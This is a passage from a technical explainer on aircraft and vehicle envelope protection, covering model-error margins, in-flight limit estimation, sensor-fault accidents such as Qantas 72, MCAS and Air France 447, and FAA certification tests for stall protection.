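| Constant, strong | −40.5 m | 22.1 m | 25.4 m |
| Constant, weak | −202.5 m | 1.0 m | 4.7 m |
| Constant, weaker | −253.1 m | −0.5 m | 3.5 m |
| Fades away from the limit | −4.4 m | 0.4 m | 4.7 m |
| Fades faster | −3.8 m | −1.3 m | 2.2 m |

Five of the nine settings kept h above zero. The strong constant correction was safe, but it roughly doubled the intended 25-metre gap in ordinary driving. The first fading correction also held the limit and added less than a fifth of that extra distance.

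The theoretical guarantees are much less reassuring than the measurements. A guarantee of −4.4 metres does not rule out a collision, because the safe distance at a standstill is only 2 metres. The guarantees are also a poor guide to which setting works best, since the last setting in the table has the best guarantee and the worst measured result. The guarantee covers the worst possible disturbance of a given size, whereas the lorry met one particular disturbance, a lag in its brakes. Alan and colleagues chose good settings by driving the lorry as well as by calculation, which seems the sensible way to use the method for now.

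A designer can also deliberately leave dynamics out of the model and treat their effect as a disturbance. The filter in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model in which each joint moves at exactly the requested speed. A second controller works out the joint torques and the forces on the feet. The filter treats the difference between the requested and actual joint speeds as the disturbance.

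This division keeps the filter's calculation manageable, and safety does not depend entirely on an accurate model of the whole body. The filter still needs a bound on how far the second controller may deviate from its requests, and a shove or a slipping foot could push the error past that bound. Lee and colleagues report larger safety margins when the model was wrong. They also enforced several limits on the real robot while it walked, followed a remote operator and balanced on one leg.

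### Planning inside a tube

Model error is a particular problem for predictive filters because it accumulates along the plan. Suppose gusts can push a drone up to 2 centimetres off course between updates. Over a plan of 27 updates, the error could reach 54 centimetres. A filter that allowed for the full 54 centimetres would keep the drone out of many gaps it could safely fly through.

Tube predictive control takes into account that the drone will correct its course on the way. The computer plans a path for an ideal machine, and a simple feedback rule pulls the real machine towards that path:

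u = u_plan + K(x − x_plan)

where K sets the strength of the correction. If feedback halves the existing error at each update, the worst error settles at 2/(1 − 0.5), or 4 centimetres. The real drone therefore stays inside a tube with a radius of 4 centimetres around the plan. The planner only has to keep the whole tube clear of obstacles.

The planner must also leave some control for the feedback. On a vehicle that can brake at 4 m/s², it might plan with at most 3.5 m/s² and reserve the rest for corrections. The resulting guarantee is that the machine stays in the tube and the filter can always find another safe plan.

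This guarantee fails if a disturbance exceeds the bound or the feedback rule runs out of control authority. The rule can also stop working if the machine's behaviour changes inside the tube. Near a stall, for example, raising the angle of attack to add lift starts to reduce it instead. Designers therefore have to check that feedback shrinks the error everywhere in the tube, not just near the centre.

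### Updating the model during operation

Robust methods use the same bound throughout, whereas an adaptive controller uses measurements to narrow the range of possible models as it works. Suppose a designer knows only that the brakes' maximum deceleration is between 2 and 4 m/s². The filter assumes the lowest value at first, so it permits 7.1 m/s at 12.5 metres from the wall. If later measurements rule out anything below 2.8 m/s², the permitted speed rises to 8.4 m/s.

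This approach can keep a strict guarantee if the true value stays within the original range and the software discards only values that the measurements rule out. A sudden change, such as a patch of ice on the road, can make a discarded value the true one. A disturbance larger than the software allows for can cause the software to discard the true value.

Some parameters also cannot be measured safely in ordinary operation. If a car brakes at 1 m/s² on an icy road, the driver learns that the tyres have enough grip for that, but not whether they have enough for 4 m/s². The only way to find the limit of grip directly is to reach it, which the protection should prevent.

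A learned model can capture errors that an engineer cannot write as a single parameter, such as the way a drone's lift changes near the ground. Some learned models also give a range for their own error. A filter can treat that range like any other bound, but the guarantee is then statistical. If each bound has a 99% chance of being correct, a filter running 20 times a second would use a wrong one about every five seconds on average. The designer therefore needs the probability that the bounds hold throughout the whole operation.

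The range must also hold in conditions unlike those in the training data. Chaubey and colleagues note that learning-based assistance typically lacks hard guarantees beyond its data. A cautious design could use the learned model in conditions the training data covers and return to a wide, fixed bound elsewhere. This would reduce performance in unfamiliar conditions, where the evidence for a tighter limit is weakest.

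### How ice and damage change an aircraft

Ice roughens and reshapes a wing, so the air separates from it at a smaller angle of attack. If a clean wing stalls at 17 degrees, the protection might stop the pilot at 15. But if ice lowers the stall angle to 13 degrees, a pilot who pulls fully back will stall the aircraft even though the protection is working as designed. Ice that reduces maximum lift by 20% raises the stalling speed by about 12%, for example from 120 to 134 knots. Ice also adds drag, which slows the aircraft towards that speed unless someone adds thrust.

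Feedback on angle of attack does not help here, because the error is in the envelope itself rather than in the aircraft's response to the elevator. The computers can hold the angle perfectly at 15 degrees, even though 15 is now the wrong target.

Damage can shrink the safe set even when it leaves the stall angle unchanged. In the earlier example of a damaged wing, the ailerons needed 20 of their 25 degrees of travel to stop the aircraft rolling left, so only a fifth of the normal control remained for rolling right. Suppose an intact aircraft can slow a roll at 30 degrees per second squared. By the stopping formula used for angle of attack, it needs 3.75 degrees of bank to stop a leftward roll of 15 degrees per second, while the damaged aircraft needs almost 19. A protection designed for normal control would start about 15 degrees too late and overshoot its bank limit by that amount.

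Structural damage is harder to allow for. A cracked wing might fail below 2.5 g, yet respond normally until then. The computers could detect unusual aileron positions, but without sensors in the structure they could not directly detect that the load limit had fallen.

### Re-estimating the envelope in flight

Lombaerts and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center and Delft University of Technology, replaced the fixed limits of an A320-type aircraft with limits that the computers update in flight. A separate algorithm estimates the wing's present lift and its stall angle. The protection uses these estimates to calculate the minimum speed:

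V_min = √(2nW / (ρS(C_L,max − ΔC)))

This is the stalling-speed formula from the first section, with an allowance ΔC for error in the estimated maximum lift. The software also calculates limits on load factor, bank, pitch and climb angle from the aircraft's current speed and thrust. Because all these limits come from the same estimates, they change together. When the aircraft slows to its stalling speed, for instance, the permitted bank and extra load both fall to zero.

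The price of caution depends on which limit the pilot needs. The paper gives these figures for a speed of 83 metres a second at 4,000 metres:

| Allowance for error in maximum lift | Minimum speed | Maximum bank | Load available above 1 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9 m/s | 53.4° | 0.68 g |
| 5% | 65.6 m/s | 51.2° | 0.59 g |
| 10% | 67.4 m/s | 48.6° | 0.51 g |
| 15% | 69.3 m/s | 45.5° | 0.43 g |

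A 15% allowance raises the minimum speed by only 8%, but it removes more than a third of the load a pilot could use to pull up. An estimate accurate to 5% would therefore be much more useful in an emergency than one accurate to 15%.

The simulator test with seven airline pilots, described earlier, included an approach to Amsterdam in freezing rain. Air traffic control asked the pilots to fly as slowly as possible because of traffic ahead. Ice then built up gradually before a turn towards the runway, and gusts made the change harder to notice. The wings need extra lift in a turn, so the scenario combined low speed, a lower stall angle and a higher demand for lift.

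Flying with the conventional protection instead of the updated limits, one experienced pilot briefly exceeded the stall angle, which ice had lowered, but noticed the loss of lift and recovered. Less experienced pilots handled the situation less well. Ice had also reduced the maximum safe bank angle by more than 10 degrees, and nothing in the cockpit showed this.

With the new system, the enforced limit stayed 2 degrees below the true stall angle. The pilot saw the reduced performance on the display and chose to fly faster. He also banked more steeply in the turn while keeping at least the same margin, because the higher speed left more lift available.

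Such decisions, as well as the hard limits, may therefore help explain why the pilots as a group kept larger margins. Lombaerts and colleagues caution that they had too few pilots and repetitions for a full statistical analysis.

The results show more about how pilots use updated limits than about how accurately an aircraft could estimate them. An airliner in normal flight stays well below its stall angle, so its computers have to infer that angle from changes in lift and drag at smaller angles. For the other scenario, a violent downdraught, the researchers assumed that the aircraft could measure the wind in real time, perhaps with laser sensors still in development. The simulated stall was also an approximation, because the method they used to calculate the aircraft's aerodynamics could not predict stalls. They added a stall and adjusted it to match the A320's stalling speeds.

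Two further simplifications matter for a real design. The simulation left out the effect of ice on roll, which can be severe if one wing carries more than the other. The software also allowed a bank of 30 degrees in every condition, even if the aircraft would stall there. Neither scenario included damage, although the designers intended the method to handle failures as well as ice.

### Can the operator make up for a wrong model?

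An operator can compensate for an error in the model if they know about it and the protection still allows a suitable command. When the limit is too loose, both hard and soft limits let the operator act more cautiously than the limit requires. A driver who knows the road is wet can brake at 30 metres, and a filter that only caps acceleration will pass the command unchanged. A pilot who knows the wings are icy can fly faster and pull up less sharply.

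Neither kind of limit helps an operator who does not know about the error, because a hard limit stops the stick too late and a soft limit makes it heavy too late. Training can make this worse, because a pilot who has learned to pull fully back after a terrain warning will go straight to the wrong angle. The light force on a soft-limited column may also lead the pilot to believe in a margin that no longer exists. Showing operators the changed limits, as the display in the icing test did, lets them adjust before the protection has to act.

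Soft and hard limits differ when the model is too cautious. Suppose a drone's software still assumes a heavy load after the drone has dropped it. A soft limit lets the operator use the extra climb performance, whereas a hard limit withholds it even if the drone is about to hit a tree. But the operator needs a reason to believe the limit is wrong in this case before overriding it. A driver whose car always stops 3 metres short of the wall may get used to overriding the limit, and do so even when the brakes are weak.

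Errors in timing are the hardest for an operator to correct. If a machine responds 0.3 seconds late, an operator who sees nothing happen may increase the command while the controller does the same. Both corrections then take effect together, and the machine overshoots. If the operator pushed through a soft limit, the overshoot would be larger. A hard limit would cap the operator's contribution to the overshoot, but only at the value in the faulty model.

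A designer can make better use of the operator's knowledge by letting the operator change the model. For example, a pilot could select an icing mode that lowers the limit on angle of attack, or a driver could report a trailer that the car has not detected. The software could then enforce the stricter of two limits, one based on its own estimate and the other on the operator's report. A pilot who forgot to report ice would be no worse protected than without the icing mode, and one who forgot to cancel the report would lose some performance but keep the margin from the stall.

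## Handling false sensor data and loss of protection

A system that can lower the nose to prevent a stall can also lower it when there is no stall, because the elevators move the same way whether the measurement is true or false. Suppose an aircraft's wings stall at an angle of attack of 17 degrees and produce no lift at −3 degrees. If the computers reduce the angle by 6 degrees at the stall, it falls to 11 degrees and air flows smoothly over the wings again. If they make the same correction while the aircraft is cruising at 2.3 degrees, the angle falls to −3.7 degrees and the wings push slightly downwards. The load factor drops below zero, and anyone without a seat belt rises towards the ceiling. If the limit is hard, the pilot cannot override the false command.

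### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, traces the cause to false angle-of-attack data from one of three air data inertial reference units. These units process readings from the aircraft's vanes, pressure probes and motion sensors, and pass the results to the flight control computers.

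Two minutes before the nose dropped, unit 1 began sending spikes (brief, wrong values). Its processor had probably labeled the value of another quantity as angle of attack. The unit did not mark these false angles as invalid.

The flight control computers compared the three angles 25 times a second and had several defences against a wrong one:

- If an angle differed from the middle value by more than a threshold for over a second, they ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
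- If angle 1 or 2 strayed too far from the middle value, they held the last good figure for 1.2 seconds.
- Otherwise they used the average of angles 1 and 2, and limited how fast that average could change.

Using the middle value would have been simpler and would have excluded the spikes. Airbus chose the average because sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways through the air, sensors 2 and 3 can both be wrong by a similar amount, which would make the middle value wrong too.

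The weakness was that the computers accepted the next average at the end of the 1.2-second hold without comparing the three angles or limiting the change.

| Time since the first spike began | Angle 1 | Response of the computers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | False | They hold the last good figure, 2.3° |
| Less than 1 s | Correct again | They do not reject unit 1, because the spike was too short |
| 1.2 s | 50.6°, a second spike | They average it with 2.3° from sensor 2 and accept the result, about 26° |
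| About 1.6 s | Correct again | They let the figure fall only gradually towards 2.3° |

The limit on the rate of change, which was meant to exclude false values, then slowed the return to the correct value. For about 1.8 seconds, the computers commanded nose-down elevator and the pilots' sidesticks had no effect on pitch. The stall protection contributed 4 degrees of elevator, and another 6 came from a function that counters the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high Mach numbers and high angles of attack.

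A larger spike, above 57.7 degrees, would have done less harm. With sensor 2 at 2.3 degrees, it would have raised the average above 30 degrees, and the computers would have switched to a fallback mode without stall protection.

The aircraft descended 690 feet. Less than three minutes later, a more complicated series of spikes caused a second, weaker pitch-down. The sidesticks had no effect for about 2.8 seconds during this pitch-down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew suffered injuries, 12 of them serious. More than 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened. The crew landed at Learmonth 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

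Redundant computers did not help much, because they shared the flaw. Each one had two channels that calculated the same command and compared results, and both channels accepted the false angle. Their results differed only because they had sampled the angle at slightly different moments. Because of that difference, control of the elevators passed from the first computer to a second, which ran the same algorithm and commanded the second pitch-down.

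Airbus had introduced the flaw in 1991 or 1992, when it redesigned the algorithm to correct a problem found in flight testing. The flaw led to a pitch-down only once in over 28 million flight hours. The same unit had produced spikes for half an hour in September 2006 with no reported effect on the flight path, presumably because no two spikes had the timing needed to trigger the flaw.

Within days of the accident, Airbus told crews how to switch off a unit with this fault. It then removed the 1.2-second hold from the software and added a check for angles that oscillate. If a unit fails this check, the software now excludes it from voting for the rest of the flight. According to the ATSB, nobody could establish what had triggered the spikes.

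### When sensors agree on a wrong value

When Airbus developed the A330, its engineers recognised that two sensors could give similar wrong readings at the same time, and that the computers would then reject the correct reading from the remaining sensor. They judged this extremely improbable.

A similar failure occurred on a Lufthansa A321 flying from Bilbao to Munich on 5 November 2014. During the climb, two of its three angle-of-attack vanes froze in nearly the same position. The third kept moving correctly, but the computers treated it as faulty because it disagreed with the other two.

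The frozen value was harmless at first because it was a normal angle for that part of the climb. But the angle at which the protection engages falls as the Mach number rises. Suppose the vanes had frozen at 4.5 degrees, and the threshold fell from 8 degrees early in the climb to 4 in cruise. The protection would then engage even if the true angle were only 2 degrees.

At about 31,000 feet, the A321 lowered its nose and began a descent that reached 4,000 feet a minute. The crew levelled off near 27,000 feet but had to hold the stick well back to stay there. The Qantas spikes ended by themselves, but a frozen vane can keep the protection active indefinitely, because lowering the nose reduces the true angle of attack without changing the measured one.

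The crew stopped the nose-down command by switching off an air data unit, which put the computers into a fallback mode. Nobody was hurt. European regulators then issued an emergency instruction for crews in this situation to switch off two of the three units.

The same fault can also prevent the protection from acting when it is needed. In November 2008, two vanes on an A320 froze near Perpignan, France, because water had entered them when workers washed the aircraft. The crew slowed down to check the low-speed protection, but the frozen vanes showed a safe angle and the protection never engaged. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing all seven people aboard.

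A short calculation shows why common faults matter so much. Suppose each of three sensors has a 1 in 10,000 chance per flight of reading falsely high, and the same chance of being stuck low. If the faults are independent, the probabilities are roughly:

| Protection acts when a high angle comes from | False intervention | No protection when needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor | 3 in 10,000 | 1 in a trillion |
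| Any two sensors | 3 in 100 million | 3 in 100 million |
| All three sensors | 1 in a trillion | 3 in 10,000 |

Requiring two sensors to agree seems to solve both problems only if the sensors fail independently. If one fault in a hundred affects two sensors in the same way, the rate of false interventions rises to about 3 in a million, a hundred times the figure in the table. Preventing water and ice from disabling several vanes at once would reduce this rate more than adding vanes of the same design, which does little.

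### MCAS on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has conventional controls, but also a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The aircraft's engines are larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, which makes the nose more likely to rise at high angles of attack. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the measured angle of attack was too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down.

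The original MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. At low speed it could move the stabiliser at about 0.27 degrees a second for just over nine seconds, or 2.5 degrees in all. If the pilot trimmed the nose back up and the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

MCAS limited each nose-down trim movement to 2.5 degrees but did not limit the total. If a pilot reversed only 2 degrees of each movement, the nose-down trim would grow by half a degree each time and reach 5 degrees after ten cycles. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019 after another false sensor reading triggered MCAS. The two accidents killed 346 people.

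Boeing changed MCAS before the 737 MAX returned to service in late 2020. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and switches off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. The aircraft then has to fly without MCAS, because comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong but not which one. MCAS also acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilot can counter with the control column.

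It is disputed whether MCAS is envelope protection. Boeing said it was meant to make the column forces near a stall feel like those of earlier 737s, not to prevent stalls. A panel of international aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that it could count as a stall protection system, depending on how the aircraft would stall without it. MCAS does not hold the aircraft at a limit as an A320's protection does, and pilots can trim against it. But it is relevant here because, like envelope protection, it automatically commands the nose down when the angle of attack is high.

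### The JetBlue A320 and software L104

False data can also arise inside a flight control computer. On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Gulf of Mexico, in smooth air and clear weather, when it pitched down without a command from the crew. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, according to *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025), a page on NTSB Reports, an independent website that republishes US investigation records. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa, Florida.

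The autopilot stayed on, and BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* reports that it corrected the pitch-down after four or five seconds. The pitch-down probably happened while control was passing between the two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move those control surfaces. In its report to the FAA, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*, JetBlue identified ELAC 2 as the source and said it had replaced the computer.

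Four weeks later, Airbus told airlines to replace software version L104 with the earlier L103+ on a large number of aircraft before their next flight. Regulators made this mandatory the same day. FAA (2026) estimated that about 550 of the 2,007 US-registered aircraft covered by its order might need the change. The worst case it described was an elevator movement violent enough to exceed the aircraft's structural strength.

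Airbus attributes the problem to radiation. *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), its alert to airlines, describes a vulnerability to solar flares in one type of ELAC when it runs L104. A fast particle that strikes a memory cell can change a 0 to a 1, or the reverse, an error called a single event upset. Airbus (2025) stated publicly that "intense solar radiation" may corrupt data critical to the flight controls.

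The Sun may not have been the source that day. *Single Event Upset*, from Belgium's solar data centre SIDC, notes that the Sun produced no burst of high-energy protons in late October, which makes a cosmic ray more likely. It also reports that Airbus reached its explanation by ruling out other scenarios on a test rig with real aircraft components. Such evidence can be persuasive, but it depends on the engineers having thought of every alternative.

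Official accounts are more cautious. The NTSB text calls the software design a "possible contributing factor" and gives no probable cause. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) reports that the investigation was still open in May 2026. *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134*, which the European regulator EASA issued in July 2026, keeps L104 off the affected aircraft and still describes the computer's malfunction only as a possible factor. None of these accounts attributes the pitch-down to envelope protection.

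Voting works well against a random bit flip, because one particle is unlikely to corrupt several computers in the same way. Daniels, a safety engineer, describes another defence from his work on the A380's landing gear. The software kept three copies of each critical value, one with every bit reversed, so it could detect a damaged copy and restore it from the others. He suspects that L104 added a function without enough of this protection or cross-checking, but says this is a guess.

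### What remains in a fallback mode

When the computers can no longer trust their data, they can stop enforcing the limits that depend on it. Airbus calls its main fallback modes alternate law and direct law. On an A330 they differ from normal law roughly as follows:

| Mode | What the stick commands in pitch | Limit on angle of attack | Limit on load factor | Automatic trim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
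| Normal law | Flight path, through load factor | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to AlphaProt |
| Alternate law | As in normal law | No; a stall warning sounds | Yes | Yes |
| Direct law | Elevator position | No; a stall warning sounds | No | No |

In some forms of alternate law, the computers also lower the nose gently at low speed, but the pilot can override this.

Alternate law can be harder to recognise than direct law because the aircraft still responds to small stick movements as it does in normal law. The difference appears near the stall, where the pilot can no longer safely pull the stick fully back.

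### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed, on an Air France A330 flying over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The probes had the same design and were in the same cloud, so all three airspeed readings became unreliable. This time the computers detected the problem. The autopilot and automatic throttle disconnected, and the aircraft switched from normal law to alternate law, which removed the limit on angle of attack.

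The aircraft was flying level at 35,000 feet and needed only small corrections. The pilot flying pulled back and climbed to about 38,000 feet, losing speed. He kept pulling back after the stall warning sounded. The wings stalled, and the aircraft fell at more than 10,000 feet a minute as its angle of attack rose above 40 degrees.

Automatic trim worsened the situation. In normal law it would have stopped at AlphaProt, but in alternate law it kept following the pilot's nose-up commands. In about a minute, the stabiliser moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up, and it stayed there until the end of the flight.

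The stall warning then misled the crew. It had sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but stopped when the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, because the computers treated angle-of-attack readings as invalid below that speed. Pulling back on the stick could therefore silence the warning. When the pilot correctly eased the stick forward, the speed rose, the readings became valid and the warning returned.

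The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard. The airspeed readings had been wrong for only about a minute. French investigators found that the crew never identified the stall, and that neither pilot mentioned the warning.

The central display showed the crew a message that the aircraft was in alternate law with protections lost, and the pilot not flying read part of it aloud. But he was reading it among other failure messages, and it included no instructions for using the stick differently.

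The angle-of-attack vanes were still working when the protection disappeared. In principle, a designer could have kept a limit based on the last reliable Mach number or a cautious assumption about it. That limit would have been too strict in some conditions and too loose in others, but it might still have prevented an angle of attack of 40 degrees.

### Checking a measurement against the aircraft's motion

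Comparing sensors with each other cannot expose a fault they share. Comparing them with a different kind of measurement sometimes can. With the wings level and no vertical wind, the angle of attack is

α ≈ θ − γ

where θ is the angle of the nose above the horizon and γ is the angle of the flight path. An aircraft in level flight with its nose up 2.3 degrees therefore has an angle of attack of about 2.3 degrees. A reading of 50.6 would fail this check, and so would frozen vanes if they were far enough from the calculated angle.

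Wind limits how strict the check can be. At an airspeed of 230 metres a second, a vertical gust of 10 metres a second changes the true angle of attack by about 2.5 degrees, so the software has to tolerate at least that much disagreement. The comparison also needs attitude data from a healthy source. On the Qantas flight, the unit that sent false angles of attack also sent false attitude data, though it marked nearly all of the attitude data as invalid.

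A check on the rate of change needs no second measurement. At 25 samples a second, a jump from 2.3 to 50.6 degrees between two samples is a rate of more than 1,200 degrees a second, which no airliner can achieve. The check would catch a spike but not a frozen vane, whose readings change too little. The ATSB names similar checks that would have prevented the Qantas accident or made it less severe, but notes that each addition increases complexity and may introduce new errors, just as a correction introduced the algorithm's original flaw.

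Flight 447's stall warning shows that a plausibility check can also reject correct data. The aircraft had reached airspeeds below 60 knots, which were implausible for an airliner in flight. Designers should therefore test these checks both with faulty sensors and in the extreme conditions the protection exists for.

### Disconnecting the protection

A disconnect helps only if the crew has time to use it. On the Qantas flight, the first command lasted less than two seconds, ending before the pilots could have found a switch. The Lufthansa crew had time because their fault persisted. Limited authority is therefore the main defence against brief faults, and a disconnect is more useful against lasting ones.

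The aircraft must also be controllable after the protection is disconnected. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 cut the electrical power to the stabiliser, which stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser well out of trim. At the speed they were flying, the air loads made the manual trim wheel very hard to turn. The crew appear to have switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. A better disconnect would stop the false command and leave the pilot an easy way to undo its effect.

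Switching off a faulty sensor can be better than switching off the whole protection, since the remaining sensors may be enough to keep it working. But doing so has to remove all the false data. When a similar unit failed on another Qantas A330 in December 2008, the crew followed Airbus's new procedure, which stopped the false air data but not the unit's inertial data, so Airbus had to revise it.

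### Telling the crew which protections remain

On the A330 of that time, the flight control computers could reject a unit's air data for the rest of a flight without alerting the crew. Rejecting one unit's data did not remove the protection, but it left less redundancy if another fault occurred. The Qantas crew, however, received many warnings, most of them false.

A useful message would identify the lost protection and how the pilot's actions need to change. "Full back stick can stall the aircraft" is more useful than "alternate law", which requires the pilot to remember a table of modes. A permanent mark beside the speed or attitude display would also help, because a crew dealing with several failures may read a text message once and forget it. Pilots still need training to recognise a real stall warning after years of flying an aircraft that normally prevents stalls.

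### Balancing false and missed interventions

Stricter checks on sensor data prevent false interventions but may also block necessary ones. Let P be the probability, given the readings, that the aircraft is really about to stall. Let M be the harm if the protection fails to act in a real emergency, and F the harm if it acts without one. Acting is the better choice when

P × M > (1 − P) × F

or, rearranged, when P > F/(F + M).

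Suppose a stall is imminent on one flight in 100,000, and a single sensor reads falsely high on one in 10,000. Only one in 11 high readings is then real, so the probability of a real stall after a high reading is about 9%. If a false intervention does only a hundredth of the harm of a missed stall, the system should act when that probability exceeds about 1%, so one sensor is enough. If a false intervention can destroy the aircraft, as MCAS's repeated commands could, it does about as much harm as a missed stall. The threshold is then 50%, and a high reading from one sensor falls far below it.

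With the two-sensor rule from the voting example, about 3 flights in a million would have false high readings, mostly from common faults. P would be about 77%, enough for either system. The acceptable amount of authority therefore depends on data quality, and a designer who cannot improve the sensors can instead reduce the harm of a false command.

Waiting for confirmation also improves P, but it delays the response to a real stall. The A330's stall protection acted immediately above 500 feet, but below that height it acted only after the measured angle had stayed above the threshold for two seconds. Since the computers rejected a unit that disagreed with the others for more than one second, spikes from a single unit could not trigger the protection near the ground. But if the angle is rising at 5 degrees a second, it will be 10 degrees past the threshold before the protection acts.

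In Airbus simulations after the Qantas accident, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet of height after a false pitch-down just above 500 feet, even if the crew did nothing. That supports letting the protection act without delay when the aircraft is above 500 feet. Nearer the ground, there is less room to recover from either a false command or a real stall.

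## Testing and certifying the protection

The A330's two-second wait near the ground reflected a judgement about which error does more harm. Someone other than the designer has to check such judgements before the aircraft carries passengers. A general claim that the protection is safe is hard to assess, so it has to be broken down into questions that can be tested. The table summarizes what the FAA asked of the A380 and later aircraft.

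| Question | Test | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the protection hold under the worst command? | Pull the stick fully back as fast as possible | The aircraft stalls or becomes dangerous to fly |
| Does it leave normal operation alone? | Fly ordinary climbs, turns and approaches, including in turbulence | A limit or automatic thrust engages without need |
| Does it engage smoothly? | Approach each limit slowly, then quickly | A jolt, an oscillation or a drop of the nose that feels like a stall |
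| Does it allow recovery from outside the envelope? | Begin a recovery from an extreme attitude | The protection resists the recovery |
| Does it fail without creating a new hazard? | Introduce sensor and computer faults | A false limit leaves too little control, or the crew do not learn that protection has gone |

Testers have to consider the first two questions together, because a system could do well on the first by interfering with every command, or on the second by never acting.

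### Why regulators wrote special conditions

Under the ordinary US rules for airliners (part 25), test pilots slow an aircraft until it stalls to check that a warning comes first and that the aircraft behaves acceptably. An aircraft whose computers prevent the stall cannot complete this test. The FAA says it designed its standards for less advanced protection, such as stick shakers and pushers.

When the existing rules do not fit a new feature, the FAA issues special conditions, which are requirements for a particular aircraft type. They must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing rules. The agency usually publishes a draft for comment, and Boeing has used this process to object to many details of Airbus's designs.

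The same gap appears whenever a computer takes over a task the rules expect a pilot to do. AVweb's *FAA Sets Rules for Embraer's Automatic Takeoff System* describes a system that raises the nose of an E195-E2 airliner at take-off. The existing tests allow for differences in pilots' technique, so the FAA proposed to test the effects of sensor accuracy and system tolerances instead. With both engines working, the system may lengthen the take-off distance by no more than 1%.

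### Full back stick in the A321neo XLR

In May 2024, the FAA set conditions for stall protection on the Airbus A321neo XLR, a long-range airliner. In the basic test, the pilot slows the aircraft by no more than 1 knot per second until the stick reaches its rear stop. The pilot holds it there until the aircraft is flying steadily, then recovers in the normal way.

Crews fly this test both straight and in turns banked at 30 degrees. In a level turn at that angle, the wings carry 1.15 times the aircraft's weight, so the aircraft reaches its maximum angle of attack at a speed about 7% higher than in straight flight. The tests also cover two power settings and all likely combinations of flaps, landing gear and speed brakes. In all these tests, the aircraft must not pitch up abnormally, drop its nose as if stalled, or roll or yaw without a command.

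Pilots then repeat the manoeuvre at faster rates, up to the fastest the aircraft can achieve. In the earlier example of a slowing airliner, the angle of attack rose by about 0.3 degrees a second near its maximum. An abrupt pull can raise it by several degrees a second, and the amount it increases before the system can stop it grows with the square of that rate. A system that holds its limit in the slow test may therefore overshoot it in the fast one.

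The FAA accepts a brief overshoot of the limit, as on the A380, if the aircraft does not become dangerous. But the pilot must be able to reach the limit from normal operating speeds about as quickly as in a conventional airliner.

In another test, with the protection removed or its limit raised, the crew slow the aircraft to the angle of attack at which lift is greatest. The aircraft must remain controllable at that angle, and the pilot must still be able to reduce it. This test shows how the aircraft would handle if the protection failed.

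#### Ice and wind shear

The XLR's pilots approach the limit by slowing at up to 2 knots a second with ice on the aircraft and the anti-ice system working. They also test the aircraft with the ice that builds up before the system starts to work, slowing at 1 knot a second and holding full back stick for at least three seconds, both with and without alpha floor, the automatic increase in thrust.

Boeing wanted the FAA to require 3 knots a second, as it had for the Airbus A350-900, instead of 2. The agency refused because the XLR's flight control system builds on an earlier A321neo design certified at 2. Two months before, the FAA had set 3 knots a second for the Gulfstream G700 and G800 business jets. By the stopping formula, stopping the rise takes 2.25 times as much angle at 3 knots a second as at 2. Consistency with an earlier aircraft is a practical reason for the lower figure, but it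 does not explain why one design needs a less demanding ice test than another.

Airbus and Boeing also differed over how much ice Airbus could ignore. For certain take-off and climb calculations, the XLR conditions let Airbus disregard ice if it raises the minimum speed by less than 2.5 knots or 2.5%, whichever is greater. A 2.5% rise in minimum speed corresponds to losing about 5% of maximum lift. Boeing asked the FAA to remove this allowance. The agency kept it, citing the service record of earlier A321s, for which the allowance had been twice as large.

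Wind shear is harder to test because a crew cannot produce dangerous conditions on demand. The protection must prevent stalls caused by gusts and wind shear at low speed, without hindering the pilot's recovery. Airbus may show this with a combination of flight tests, simulation and analysis. It needs to demonstrate the behaviour only on an aircraft free of ice, provided the results also support conclusions about an aircraft with ice.

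The FAA also looks for unnecessary interventions. Alpha floor must not add thrust during normal manoeuvres or in turbulence unless the extra thrust is appropriate.

#### Stall warning after a failure

The XLR needs no separate stall warning while its protection works, but it must have one after any protection failure that Airbus cannot show to be extremely improbable. In ice, the warning must begin at least 3 knots or 3% above the stall speed. An aircraft slowing by 1 knot a second would lose 3 knots in three seconds. The Gulfstream conditions specify the reaction time directly, requiring the warning in ice to come early enough that a pilot who starts to recover three seconds later can still avoid a stall.

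Tests like these might not have exposed the fault in Air France Flight 447's stall warning, because they cover the approach to a stall and the warning stopped when the aircraft was already deeply stalled.

### No general rule yet

The FAA had not replaced these special conditions with a general rule by September 2026. A working group of its advisory committee proposed one in a 2017 report, and Boeing repeatedly cited the draft in its comments on the XLR. The Gulfstream conditions use much of the group's wording but apply only to the named aircraft.

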